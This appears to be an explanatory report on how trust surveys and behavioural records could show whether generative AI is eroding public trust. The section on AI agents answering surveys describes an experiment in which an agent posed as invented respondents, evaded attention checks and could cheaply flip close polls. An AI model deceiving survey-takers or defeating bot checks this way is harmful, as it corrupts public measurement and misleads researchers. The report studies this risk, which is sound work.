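Nearly all of these experiments exposed people once and questioned them within minutes. What repeated exposure would do depends on how much of each loss survives until the next one. If every exposure lowers trust by a, and a share r of the accumulated loss survives to the next exposure, the total loss approaches

a + ar + ar² + … = a / (1 − r)

The German quiz lowered trust by 0.05 standard deviations. If half the loss remains at each new exposure, the total settles at 0.1, which would be hard to notice. If 95% remains, it settles at 1 standard deviation, a collapse in trust. An experiment with a single exposure measures the loss per exposure (a) but not the fraction that remains (r), so its result is compatible with either outcome. Budak and colleagues in effect expect r to be low, while Bak-Coleman and colleagues think it can be high.

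The formula also assumes that the fiftieth fake does as much damage as the first. People may get used to fakes, which would make the total smaller, or they may give up on video altogether after enough disappointments, which would make it larger. In experiments with political speeches, changing the proportion of fakes barely affected how well people told real speeches from false ones. This is slightly reassuring, but the experiments measured discernment over a short session, and people could lose trust for a long time without becoming less discerning. To estimate r, researchers would have to expose the same people to fakes every week for several months and keep measuring their trust after the exposure stopped.

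The experiments on AI content measured trust in a clip, an article, a newspaper or the news in general. They did not measure whether people would accept an official vote count or act on a flood warning, where lost trust would do the most harm. People who lose trust in media may not also lose trust in institutions. In the liar's dividend experiments, participants who heard a politician dismiss a true report as fake thought better of the politician but no worse of the media.

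Even if the effect on individuals lasted, what happens to a society would also depend on how institutions and audiences respond. If careful newspapers exist and people can recognise them, readers who doubt everything else may turn to them, as they did in Munich. But the same doubt could leave people without a source they all rely on if no outlet has earned that trust, or if each party's supporters trust a different one. Every participant in the German experiment came from an audience with a careful newspaper it recognised, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment on audiences without a shared trusted source.

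## What do trust surveys measure?

A trust index uses repeated surveys to track how many people say they trust something. It can cover several years, whereas an experiment can't expose a whole society to AI fakes and wait that long. The latest results are mixed. Trust in news fell worldwide in 2026, while trust in national governments held steady across a group of mostly rich countries. American trust in the media either fell or rose by five points, depending on the survey.

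### Who runs the surveys

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, publishes the *Digital News Report* every year to show publishers and researchers how people get their news. For the 2026 edition, it surveyed 97,520 people online, about 2,000 in each of 48 markets (mostly countries).

Gallup, a polling company, interviews about 1,000 American adults by telephone each June about their confidence in institutions, and asks about the media each September.

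The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has run a trust survey every two years since 2021. Governments take part to learn what makes people trust them. The latest results, in *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), cover 33 member countries and five applicants. The interviews took place mostly online between September and November 2025. National samples are about the same size as the Reuters Institute's. New Zealand's had 2,004 people, according to Transparency International New Zealand's *Drivers of Trust in Public Institutions*.

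Edelman (2026), a public relations firm, surveyed nearly 34,000 people in 28 countries online in October and November 2025 for its yearly Trust Barometer. The firm advises companies on their reputations, so it has a commercial interest in finding trust problems that companies can solve. DiResta (2026) observes in *Crisis of Trust 2026* that the overall trend has become fairly predictable and that each edition of the Barometer has its own theme, from the fall of celebrity chief executives in 2002 to "insularity" in 2026. The 2026 edition also recommends "trust brokering" tactics. This doesn't make the percentages wrong, but it is a reason to pay more attention to them than to the theme.

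The Pew Research Center, a non-profit organisation, repeats a question about trust in the federal government that academic researchers first asked in 1958. That year, 73% of Americans gave a trusting answer.

| Survey | Question | Answers that count as trust | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | Whether "you can trust most news most of the time" | Agreement | 37% across 48 markets, 25% in the US (early 2026) |
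| Gallup, media | How much "trust and confidence" people have in newspapers, TV and radio to report "fully, accurately and fairly" | Top two of four | 33% (September 2026) |
| Gallup, institutions | How much confidence people have in each of 17 institutions | Top two of four | Newspapers 17%, TV news 14%, Supreme Court 27% (June 2026) |
| OECD | "how much do you trust the national government?" | 6 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10 | 40%, with 43% reporting low or no trust (2025) |
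| Edelman | How much people trust business, government, media and non-governmental organisations "to do what is right" | Top four of nine | Average of 49% in developed countries, 66% in developing ones (2025) |
| Pew | How often people can trust the government in Washington "to do what is right" | "Just about always" or "most of the time" | 17% (September 2025) |

The percentage of people reported as trusting an institution depends heavily on which answers each organisation counts as trust. In Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), the full results of the June poll, 17% of Americans had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in newspapers and another 35% had "some". If Gallup counted "some" as trust, the figure would be 52%. An American with middling trust in the government might give it 6 out of 10 on the OECD's scale, which counts as trust, but tell Pew that it does what is right "only some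 of the time", which doesn't count.

The United States did not take part in the OECD survey, but the Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies from around the world* describes an American poll that used the same question in spring 2026. It found that 27% trusted the federal government, ten points more than Pew had found the previous September. Trust probably did not rise that much in between, because the Partnership's own figure fell slightly from its 2025 poll. Most of the gap seems to come from differences in the questions and methods. Comparing levels from different surveys is therefore of little use, and only changes within the same survey are worth comparing.

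### When the changes disagree too

Surveys can disagree even on whether trust is rising or falling. The Reuters Institute found that American trust in news fell 5 points in 2026, to 25%. *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) reports that Gallup's figure rose 5 points, to 33%.

Both surveys could be right, because the Reuters Institute compared early 2025 with early 2026 and Gallup compared one September with the next. Trust could have fallen until January and recovered by the autumn. The questions also differ. Gallup names newspapers, TV and radio, while the Reuters Institute lets people decide what counts as news.

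Gallup's rise may also be partly luck. Its polls have a margin of error of about 4 points, and the margin for a difference between two such polls is

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points

or slightly less when the percentages are far from 50. A rise of 5 points falls just short. Saad (2026), in *U.S. Media Trust*, Gallup's own account, says only that trust "edges up", which is a fair description of the country as a whole. Fischer's "sharp comeback" is a fair description of Republicans, whose trust went from 8% to 22%. If each poll included about 300 Republicans, a change of roughly 7 points would have stood out, and this one was twice that. Democrats barely moved, from 51% to 50%.

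Surveys of trust in government also conflict. The Reuters Institute cites an Edelman finding that trust in national government leaders fell by a net 16 points. The OECD, which interviewed people in the same autumn, found no decline in trust in national governments. The two surveys cover different countries, but they also measure trust in different things. In Easton's terms, people can lose specific support for the current leaders while keeping more of their diffuse support for the institution, so investigators should not use a question about leaders to measure diffuse support.

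### What fell when trust in news fell?

The Reuters Institute's global figure for trust in news fell to 37% after three years at 40%, the lowest since the series began in 2015. The drop seems to match what people who worry about AI would predict, although in the five countries where trust in news fell most, people's ratings of individual news brands fell much less. The Reuters Institute concludes that trust in individual outlets has generally held up.

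The contrast between general trust and brand ratings is a little weaker than it looks. Picking the five largest of 48 falls in general trust tends to select countries where chance exaggerated the fall, perhaps by a point or two, and the brand ratings aren't exaggerated in the same way. Still, general trust fell by 5 points or more in 19 markets, and falls that large and common can't be explained by chance.

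A better explanation is that "news" now means something different to the people answering. Social media and video networks have become the most widely used source of news worldwide, and people trust the news they find there much less. The figure is 22% for social media and 20% for answers from AI chatbots. Suppose that people get 70% of their news from traditional outlets, which 45% trust, and 30% from social media, which 22% trust. If the general figure is simply the average of the two, weighted by use, it is

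0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 22 ≈ 38%

If the split moves to 60% and 40%, the average becomes

0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 22 ≈ 36%

Trust falls by about 2 points even though nobody trusts any source less than before. The usage figures are invented, and people don't compute averages when they answer a survey, but the Reuters Institute also expects this kind of shift to lower general trust.

A drop in trust on the general question could therefore mean either that people trust careful newspapers less or that they have moved towards social media, which they correctly rate as less reliable. Telling these apart requires asking about each source and how much people use it.

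AI could have contributed to either. The share of people worried about what is real and fake online rose by 4 points to 62%, and by at least 4 points in every Western European market. The Reuters Institute links the European rise to deepfakes and "AI slop" (carelessly mass-produced AI content), along with political misinformation and the wider effects of social networks. But it attributes the fall in trust more to political instability, divisive elections and attacks on journalists. The survey can't show how much each cause contributed to the 3-point fall.

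### How long a slow decline takes to show

A loss of trust caused by AI might be slow. Suppose that it lowers trust in news by one point a year in a single country, starting from 40%, and that researchers survey 2,000 different people every year. The difference between two surveys stands out from chance only if it is larger than

1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 2,000) ≈ 3.0 points

The true decline has to be about 4.3 points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If they compared only the first survey with the latest, they would therefore have to wait five years for that chance.

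They can do a little better by fitting a straight line through all the surveys, which also uses the data from the years in between. If trust would otherwise have stayed constant, five annual surveys, spanning four years, would be enough. If elections, scandals and recessions also push true trust up or down by about 2 points in a typical year, the researchers need eight surveys, spanning seven years. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the Reuters Institute has published only four surveys since.

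Changes in trust are harder to detect in small groups. To compare media trust by age, Gallup combined three years of polls so that each age group had enough people. This blurs any change within those three years, so a sudden loss of trust among young people would be hard to see.

Combining countries reduces noise enough to leave no serious doubt that people's answers changed. With 97,520 people, a change of about 0.4 points in the average would be distinguishable from noise, and the 3-point fall is seven times that. The Reuters Institute also found statistically significant falls in 29 of 48 markets, when chance alone would have produced about one.

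A combined figure can still mislead if the countries in it change. In 2025, the share who trusted their national government was 42.7% in the 18 countries with figures from all three OECD surveys, 40.7% in the 29 with figures from the last two, and 40% in all 33. Comparing those 18 countries in 2021 (43.2%) with all 33 in 2025 would suggest a fall of 3 points, but most of that would come from adding countries with lower trust.

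These calculations also treat the surveys as random samples, and most of the online ones are not. The OECD mostly used quota sampling, in which a company recruits people who are available to answer until it has a set number from each age group, sex and so on. If the available people differ from everyone else in how much they trust, a larger sample won't correct the bias.

### The declines came before generative AI

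The steepest declines in Americans' trust in the media happened long before AI could generate convincing fakes. According to Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S*, between 68% and 72% of Americans trusted the media in the 1970s. The figure was 53% by 1997 and 44% in 2004, the year Facebook was founded. Gallup's *Americans' Trust in Media Remains at Trend Low* puts it at 32% in 2016. In September 2026 it was 33%, almost the same as ten years earlier.

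Confidence in institutions shows a similar pattern. Gallup has tracked confidence in 14 institutions for decades, and we can use its June results to calculate the average share of Americans who have "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in them.

| June poll | Average confidence in 14 institutions |
|---|---|
| 1998 | 41% |
| 2020 | 36% |
| 2022 | 26.5% |
| 2026 | 27% |

ChatGPT appeared five months after the 2022 poll. Since that poll, confidence in newspapers has gone from 16% to 17% and confidence in television news from 11% to 14%, although news is where fakes should do the most direct damage. Confidence in the medical system fell the most, from 38% to 28%. AI is probably not the main cause, since confidence had already dropped from 51% in 2020 to 38% in 2022.

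Outside the United States, trust in institutions has often not declined. In the 18 countries that the OECD has followed throughout, trust in government fell from 43.2% in 2021 to 40.8% in 2023 and then recovered to 42.7%. Gallup's *Global Confidence in Institutions* (2026), which draws on surveys in more than 140 countries, found that confidence in courts, banks, the military and elections is higher than it was 20 years ago. The United States, Britain and France are exceptions, which may explain why English-language commentary assumes a general decline.

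The most relevant figure in that review is the share of people who think their country's elections are honest. In liberal democracies, the median share peaked at 67% in 2024, when many people had expected AI fakes to flood elections. It fell to 64% in 2025, in line with the long-term average. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI has already caused a large, general loss of trust in elections.

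These figures don't rule out a small loss of trust due to AI. Without AI, trust in government might have recovered further after the pandemic and the inflation that followed, and no survey can show whether it would have. But AI tools spread to most rich countries at around the same time. Over that period, trust dropped and then rebounded past its 2021 level in Iceland and South Korea but fell steadily in the Netherlands, so the causes of these changes were mostly national.

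Economic crises can move trust levels much further. According to the OECD, the share of Greeks who tended to trust their government fell from over 50% in 2004 to 7% in 2012, during a depression that cut the country's output by a quarter. The share did not rise above 37% in the years that followed. An AI effect of one or two percentage points would not be visible among swings this large.

### Answers that follow the party

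In June 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 26% of Americans had confidence in the presidency. In June 2026, under Donald Trump, 27% did. These overall figures don't show the change in who had confidence. By 2026, 74% of Republicans did, compared with 4% of Democrats.

The same thing happened to confidence in institutions generally. In a 2025 Gallup analysis of nine institutions, reproduced by the Dreier Roundtable, Republicans' average confidence rose by 9 points after Trump replaced Biden and Democrats' fell by 5, while the national average stayed at 28%. A steady national average can therefore hide large movements in both directions. It can also move when the institutions haven't changed, because one party's supporters react more strongly than the other's to a change of government.

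This also happens outside America. The OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) reports that 54% of people who voted for a governing party trusted the national government, compared with 28% of those who didn't. Such a gap is unsurprising, since people tend to vote for politicians they trust.

The gap in trust in the civil service is more worrying, because civil servants are supposed to serve whoever governs. It grew from 10 points in 2021 to 13 in 2023 and 15 in 2025. Supporters of governing parties hardly changed their answers, but trust among everyone else fell from 47% to 42%. These people may be extending their distrust of politicians to the officials who work under them, which is the kind of spread that worried Easton. The widening gap is one of the few signs in the surveys of a gradual loss of trust that could matter later, and the national average alone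 would understate that loss. But nothing in the data connects the gap to AI, and it could shrink when other parties take office.

The Weidenbaum Center's *Party, Place, and Pocketbooks* reaches a similar conclusion about the United States, where trust has split by party, place and personal finances more than it has disappeared. Public acceptance of an honest vote count depends more on the losing side's trust than on the winning side's, so an index would be more useful if it reported the two separately instead of averaging them.

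It is also unclear how sincere partisan answers are. Someone who tells a pollster that they have no confidence in the media may mean that they have lost trust in it and never rely on it, or may just be showing which side they are on.

### The same word in different countries

China and the United Arab Emirates have the highest scores in Edelman's index, at 80, but these scores don't establish that their institutions are the most trustworthy, or even that their people trust institutions most. In a global review, Gallup found that a median of 62% of people in autocracies have confidence in their national government, compared with 47% in liberal democracies. Gallup notes that people living under censorship may not feel free to answer honestly.

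Fear can't be the whole explanation. Only 47% of people in autocracies said their elections were honest, and someone too frightened to criticise the government would presumably have praised its elections too. Many people may really approve of a government they know to be undemocratic. If so, their answers measure satisfaction and are weak evidence of whether they would believe an official statement without checking it.

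Researchers define trust differently. The OECD defines it as a belief that a person or institution will behave as well as one expects. A citizen who expects little from a government and sees those expectations met could fit this definition, although few people would call this trust. The Reuters Institute asks whether people *can* trust the news, which is closer to asking whether the news is trustworthy. Comparing levels of trust between countries is therefore risky. It is safer to compare changes within a country, as long as people there keep understanding the question in the same way.

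### What people say and what they do

People often rely on sources they say they don't trust. The Reuters Institute found that audiences consider social media less reliable for news but keep using it because it is convenient. The share of people who use AI chatbots for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, though only 20% trust the answers. The German readers who said they trusted news a little less after failing to spot AI pictures later read their newspaper more.

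A trust index could fall while people behave as before, or hold steady while their behavior changes. Expressing distrust in a survey has no consequences for the respondent, whereas ignoring a flood warning or refusing a vaccine can do serious harm, so people may express distrust long before they act on it. If so, surveys would give an early warning, but they would also give many false alarms, because most people who complain about an institution never stop using it.

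Stated trust is an even worse guide to quality. The *Columbia Journalism Review* has published an argument that trust was never a good measure of journalistic quality. Gallup's latest figures support this, since Republicans' trust in the media nearly tripled in a year and better reporting is unlikely to explain so large an increase.

In Greece, for example, unemployment fell from 16% in 2020 to 8.5% in 2025, and the state cut the time it takes to process new pensions. Yet ot.gr (2026), a Greek business news site, reported that trust in the national government fell from 32% in 2023 to 24% in 2025. The OECD suggests that trust may lag behind improvements, but Greeks may equally have judged their government on matters that unemployment and pension figures don't cover. Either way, the fall in trust doesn't show that the government had become less trustworthy, and a rise in trust wouldn't be evidence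 that AI had done no harm.

### AI agents that answer surveys

AI may also damage the surveys. In an experiment published in *PNAS* in 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood used an AI agent to fill in online questionnaires. The agent took on an invented person's age, education and views, kept track of its earlier answers and wrote in a style that fitted the person's education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the trick questions researchers use to catch careless people and bots.

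Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses from such agents, at about five cents each, would have been enough to reverse which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls before the 2024 American election.

Those polls were close, so a few responses could change the leader. Moving a trust index takes more. Suppose that 800 of 2,000 people say they trust the news, and an attacker adds 162 agents that all say they don't. The result drops from 40% to

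800 / 2,162 ≈ 37%

which matches the fall that the Reuters Institute found worldwide. At five cents a response this would cost about $8 per country, though the attacker would also need to get 162 false accounts past the survey company.

Most fake respondents are probably run by people who want the small sums that online survey companies pay and have no interest in the result. These people would want answers that attract no attention, so their agents would tend to repeat the model's estimate of a typical answer, which would make a trust index less sensitive to real change. If true trust fell from 40% to 30% but a fifth of respondents were agents that kept answering as people did before, the survey would show a fall to only 32%.

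There is no evidence that agents caused the fall in trust in news. If they had simply given distrustful answers throughout, they would have rated individual news brands lower too, but those ratings held steady. Westwood's experiment showed what an agent can do, but it did not measure how many are already answering surveys.

Bogus answers were a problem in cheap online surveys before AI agents could fill them out. Pew reported in 2024 that 12% of adults under 30 in one such survey claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Its own panel is harder to infiltrate because Pew recruits people by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, so nobody can volunteer. Gallup's June poll is similarly protected because its interviewers call randomly generated phone numbers. These methods keep out a person who wants to enrol a thousand agents, but they don't stop a genuine participant in an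 online panel from letting an AI agent answer for them.

The most exposed surveys are therefore Edelman's and the Reuters Institute's, which are conducted online, and the OECD's, which is online in nearly every country. They could move to telephone or face-to-face interviews, but these cost more. If an organisation cut its samples from 2,000 to 1,000 to pay for them, the smallest change it could detect would rise from 3.0 points to 4.3. People also answer some questions differently when they speak to an interviewer, so the switch could look like a change in trust. Running both methods together for a few years would show how much of the difference came from the method, and a gap that kept widening would be a reason to suspect that AI agents had got into the online sample.

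## Which signs other than surveys could show a loss of trust?

People who lose trust should start to behave differently, perhaps by checking more claims, ignoring more phone calls or demanding more proof of identity. Many of these actions leave records that don't depend on honest answers to a questionnaire. But people also do these things for reasons unrelated to trust, and some of the changes would be healthy.

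### Checking claims

Checking whether claims are true is the most direct behavioural sign of lost trust. Users of X can reply to a post and ask Grok, the platform's AI assistant, whether the post is true. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a count of about 1.56 million such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity, a rival assistant, between February and September 2025.

The number of requests for Grok to check claims is a poor proxy for distrust. Asking takes seconds, so people may now ask about claims they would once have silently doubted. X has also begun to reserve Grok's replies for paying subscribers when demand is high, which could reduce requests even as doubt grows.

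Knowing what people doubt is more useful. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026. Grok rated 19,042 posts either true or false, and 51.4% of those true, so about half of the doubt fell on accurate posts. Grok makes mistakes, but when the researchers checked a sample of the posts with Perplexity, its verdicts matched 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Leaving out the rhetorical requests, about a quarter of the total, barely changed the result. Only 5% of the answered requests were about whether an image or video was authentic, so most of this doubt was not about deepfakes.

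If researchers repeated the exercise every year, the share of doubted posts that are true could help them distinguish indiscriminate suspicion from better judgement. In the earlier example with 950 true items and 50 false ones, 84% of the items people rejected were true at first, and 90% were true after people became more suspicious of everything. The figure would have fallen if they had become better at spotting false items. It would also fall if false posts became more common on the platform, so researchers would need to track how common they are.

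There is already some evidence that r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where people guess whether pictures and videos are AI-made, has become more likely to mistake real items for AI-made ones. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, analysed 285 posts whose submitters later revealed the answer. The forum was right 72% of the time, but it called 55 of 166 real items AI-made. The odds of this mistake rose by roughly 16% a month over about a year. Accuracy on AI-made items seems to have improved at a similar rate, and overall accuracy did not detectably change. The forum therefore seems to have become more inclined to answer "AI-made" rather than worse at telling the two apart.

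But the forum's members are hobbyists looking for fakes, and the submitters are trying to fool them. The same trend would appear if submitters got better at finding real photographs that look artificial.

More checking is healthy if it leads people to believe what is true, but it can also just move trust from one place to another. Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so most people who asked were trusting Grok instead of the poster.

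### Avoiding news and ignoring calls

If people stopped believing the news, visits to news sites could fall within months, because people would have less reason to read it. But the German readers who lost a little trust in news visited their newspaper more. Visits can also fall for reasons unrelated to trust. For example, people can now get information from a chatbot without visiting the publisher's site, as Zhao and Berman (2025) discuss in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*.

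The total number of visits therefore matters less than which outlets receive them. Readers who abandon careless outlets for careful ones are placing their trust better, but those who abandon both will probably know less about current events, as people who left Facebook did.

Phone companies could measure how often people answer calls from unfamiliar numbers. This rate might fall within weeks of a wave of voice-cloning scams, but ordinary spam and automatic call screening would lower it too. A better measure would be how often people answer when a hospital or election office calls from a number they don't recognise, since ignoring these calls, unlike ignoring spam, might do harm. A fall in that rate would also make telephone polls less reliable.

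### Accepting defeat

If voters stopped trusting honest counts, more losing candidates might refuse to accept the results. *The Global State of Democracy 2024*, from the pro-democracy intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, reports that a losing candidate or party publicly rejected the result in one in five elections between mid-2020 and mid-2024, and that opposition parties boycotted one in ten. These figures combine all four years, so they don't show a trend. Refusing to accept a result is also the right response when a government has rigged the count, and ABS-CBN's *Disputed elections becoming a global phenomenon* quotes International IDEA as saying that some refusals express legitimate concerns while others are cynical.

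A losing candidate's claim that the vote was rigged bears on trust in the count, but a failure to concede does not by itself, because a candidate can skip the customary phone call to the winner without making such a claim. Two reports on the 2026 American midterms can therefore both be right, though they seem to conflict. Political Wire's *The Concession Call Is No Longer a Given* (2026) quotes a New York Times article suggesting that failure to concede may be more frequent than ever. Klawans (2026), in *The midterm rout could be the end of GOP election fraud claims*, reports that most Republicans were not questioning the results, unlike in earlier elections.

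A lack of fraud claims is weak evidence that trust has recovered. Political Wire's *Election Deniers Not Contesting Their Massive Losses* (2026) quotes Wired as reporting that people who had predicted a rigged vote were accepting "crushing defeats", but a heavy defeat is harder to blame on fraud than a narrow one. Candidates also follow their leaders. News From The States' *Election denialism losing steam as Trump flip flops on accepting midterm results* (2026) describes researchers and election officials waiting to see which way Trump would take the party.

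Comparing races with similar margins would deal with the first problem but leave few cases. If 10 losers in 100 close races refused to accept the result in one election, 15 refusals in the next could easily be due to chance, and it would take about 20 to suggest a real change. With elections two years apart, a gradual change could take a decade to establish.

### Spending on proof

Suppose a bank loses $4 million a year to impersonators and spends $2 million on identity checks. When voice cloning becomes cheap, the bank raises its spending on checks to $5 million, and its losses stay at $4 million. Fraud losses, the obvious outcome measure, haven't changed, but impersonation now costs the bank $9 million a year instead of $6 million.

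Spending on authentication could therefore reveal a harm that successful defences hide. The increase would probably take a year or two to appear, since organisations budget annually. New regulations or a move to online banking would also raise spending, so the cost of checking each transaction is more informative than the total. The extra spending may prevent more fraud than it costs, and in O'Neill's terms a customer with a guarantee has less need to trust. But a bank could have used the money for something else if impersonation had stayed difficult.

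Fact-checkers face a similar burden. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) found that claims involving confirmed or suspected AI content made up 24% of the checks published by Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, up from 8% a year earlier. Because fact-checkers choose what to check, these figures measure how much of Full Fact's attention goes to such content rather than how much of it the public sees.

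### Losses to impersonators

Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times the figure for 2020, according to the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency. It is tempting to treat this as a sign of falling trust, but someone who sends money to an imposter has trusted too much. Total losses are

number of attempts × share of targets who pay × average payment

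If scam attempts double and the share of targets who pay falls by a quarter, losses rise by 50% even though people have become more wary. Rising fraud is therefore better evidence of a fall in how trustworthy messages are than of a change in how much people trust them, though it does give people a reason to distrust genuine messages.

The number of scam attempts seems to have risen. The FTC attributes part of a 40% increase in reports of government imposters to fake text messages about unpaid road tolls. The size of payments has also changed. In The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, an FTC official links the overall rise in fraud losses to a sharp increase in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. The share of targets who pay would be a better guide to wariness, but it can't be calculated from official reports. *Imposter Scams Led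 Fraud Reports to the FTC for Fifth Straight Year* (Agostino, 2026) notes that most reported imposter scams involved no financial loss, and people who lose nothing are probably less likely to file a report.

AI's role is even less clear. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints about internet crime, links AI to $893 million of $20.9 billion in losses, or about 4%. Of 32,424 complaints about government impersonation, 260 mentioned AI. The FBI warns that many victims don't realise how far scammers used AI, so the AI figures are probably too low.

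### Disputes over whether a recording is genuine

Unlike most other records, court records include a ruling on whether a doubt was justified. Suppose lawyers used to challenge 10 of every 1,000 recordings as fake, and judges upheld 2 of the challenges. If lawyers now challenge 50 and judges uphold 10, recordings have become less trustworthy and the extra suspicion is reasonable. If judges still uphold only 2 of the 50, most of the new challenges are unfounded.

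Such figures would take years to accumulate, and they would miss recordings that prosecutors never submitted because proving them genuine would cost too much. New rules of evidence or more cameras could also change the numbers. Courts cannot leave software to judge whether a recording is genuine, either. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes a video from a case against protesters in Georgia that a detection tool flagged as AI-manipulated. Experts found that someone had only blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle.

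Cases of public figures calling genuine evidence fake are easier to observe. *CivicBench* (2026), a study of software for detecting AI-made political video, cites a September 2025 Associated Press report on one case. Donald Trump said that a video of items being thrown from the White House was AI, after his own team had indicated that it was real. Researchers could count such statements within days. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (2024) introduces a database of political deepfakes, which could be a model for logging false claims of fakery.

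Wojciak and anlen, of the human rights organisation WITNESS, write that cases of people mislabelling genuine content as AI are increasing faster than AI manipulation itself. They give no count, and their team analyses only what journalists and activists send it, so their claim is an informed impression rather than a measurement.

Counting dismissals would also leave out whether anyone believed them. Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* asserts that calling a true report machine-made "reliably" produces a liar's dividend, but in the experiments described earlier, the tactic mostly failed against video. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes a Sudanese public figure who said that a recording was AI-made. Most commenters rejected the claim, partly because they thought AI could not have produced the recording's inside jokes and local slang. That reasoning will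 stop working as AI improves. A useful record would therefore include how people reacted to each dismissal.

Calling a recording fake can burden whoever made it, even if the claim fails. An article on the legal website Just Security warns that human rights groups may have to prove that every clip is genuine, while the people they accuse need only say that it is fake.

### Candidates who never stand

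Some people may decide not to run for office because they expect deepfakes of themselves. Open Forum's *No anarchy in the UK* (2024) reports that online harassment of people targeted by AI fakes spiked during the British general election. It suggests that this could discourage future candidates, but doesn't measure whether the harassment has discouraged anyone from running.

Potential candidates deciding not to stand for office could indicate lost trust if they stay away because they no longer expect the public to recognise a fake. This is an indirect proxy at best, since it would be a harm even if voters' trust were unaffected. The effect would take at least one election to appear, and threats, low pay or poor chances of winning could also cause it. People who never stand don't appear in election records, so researchers would have to follow a group such as local councillors and ask those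 who don't seek higher office why.

| Sign | What would suggest lost trust | How soon | Other causes | Is more of it bad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims | A growing share of doubted claims are true | Months | Easier tools, changes in who asks | Not if people accept what proves true |
| Avoiding news | Readers leave careful outlets as well as careless ones | Months | Chatbots, prices, gloomy news | Usually |
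| Ignoring unknown callers | Fewer people answer genuine callers | Weeks | Spam, call screening | Only if genuine callers can't get through |
| Rejecting an election loss | More losers reject honest counts in similar races | Years | Party leaders, close margins | Yes, if the count was honest |
| Spending on identity checks | Cost per transaction rises | 1–2 years | Regulation, online business | It depends on the fraud prevented |
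| Impersonation losses | A smaller share of targets pay | Months | More attempts, larger payments | Higher losses are bad, but show misplaced trust |
| Court disputes over recordings | More challenges, with a smaller share upheld | Years | More recordings, new rules | Only if the challenges are unfounded |
| Dismissing true evidence as AI-made | More people believe the dismissals | Days to months | More press attention, party loyalty | Yes |
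| Deterred candidates | More potential candidates cite fakes | One election or more | Threats, pay, poor chances | Yes |

### The Carnegie proposal

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, held a workshop on how to measure such changes. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) first reviewed 86 papers on the harms of generative AI to the information environment. More than a fifth raised the concern that generative AI would reduce trust in institutions, but only nine of the 86 claimed to measure any impact, all through one-off experiments or surveys.

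The 16 participants worked through seven areas, including scams, courts, health care and elections. They concluded that any serious study has to answer four questions:

- How will it reliably detect AI-made content?
- What baseline will it compare the results with?
- Is the system it covers controlled, like a hospital, or sprawling, like a democracy?
- What else affects that system, and how will the study account for it?

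Lai and colleagues suggest baselines for several areas. For scams, researchers could compare losses with those from before generative AI. They could focus on cases where criminals imitated someone the victim knew, because the victim can usually confirm afterwards that the voice or video was fake. For courts, they could compare how often defendants won acquittal before and after generative AI by arguing that evidence was fabricated. After a natural disaster, they could count how many people ignored an order to evacuate, although people also stay because they never received the order or can't afford to leave.

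They consider trust in general too abstract to measure directly, so they narrow it to one example, the fear that fabricated papers will erode scientific knowledge. Studying this requires a baseline for the number of unreliable papers, which researchers could estimate from retraction databases and journals' records of rejected papers, and another for trust in science, which would come from a repeated poll. Together, these would help show whether a fall in trust was deserved, though retractions can also rise because editors have become more vigilant.

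The proposal's main limit is that six of its seven areas require detecting AI content. Detection tools are unreliable, and when a politician dismisses a genuine video, there is no AI content to detect. The comparison of acquittals avoids this problem because it depends on what defendants argued, not on whether anyone used AI. It may be the proposal's most useful idea for studying the liar's dividend.

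Another difficulty is that some records start too late to measure change. The FBI reported losses of over $5 million in 2025 to scams that can involve cloning a loved one's voice, close to the category that Lai and colleagues recommend. But it did not record AI involvement in earlier years, so nobody can calculate from its figures how much such fraud has grown. A follow-up, the Carnegie Endowment's *Assessing National Information Ecosystems* (2025), looks for factors that researchers could measure over decades and across countries, as climate scientists do with temperature. Court archives and retraction databases are promising because their records began before generative AI.

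### Why a single index would mislead

Combining these signs into one number could hide the mismatches that matter most. International IDEA compared experts' ratings of countries with public opinion. Experts rated freedom of expression low in Iraq, where about 55% of people were confident that they had it, and high in Romania, where less than half were. Averaging the two measures could give both countries a middling score, even though Iraqis may be too confident and Romanians not confident enough.

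Experts can be wrong too. They rated access to justice highly in the United States, but fewer than 30% of Americans were confident that courts provide it, and members of minorities were 15 points more likely to say that courts rarely or never do. These people may know about failures that the experts missed. The gap between the expert ratings and the public's answers is a reason to investigate, and averaging the two would hide it.

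An index of behaviour would also be hard to score, because an increase in the same behaviour can be good or bad. Its designers would have to decide in advance whether more checking raises or lowers the score, and either choice would sometimes be wrong.

Any indicator also becomes less reliable once people benefit from changing it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a regulator rewards a bank for lower reported fraud, and the bank responds by making its complaint form longer. Actual losses rise from $100 million to $120 million, but customers report 18% of them instead of 25%. Reported losses fall from $25 million to $21.6 million, so the bank earns its reward even though fraud got worse.

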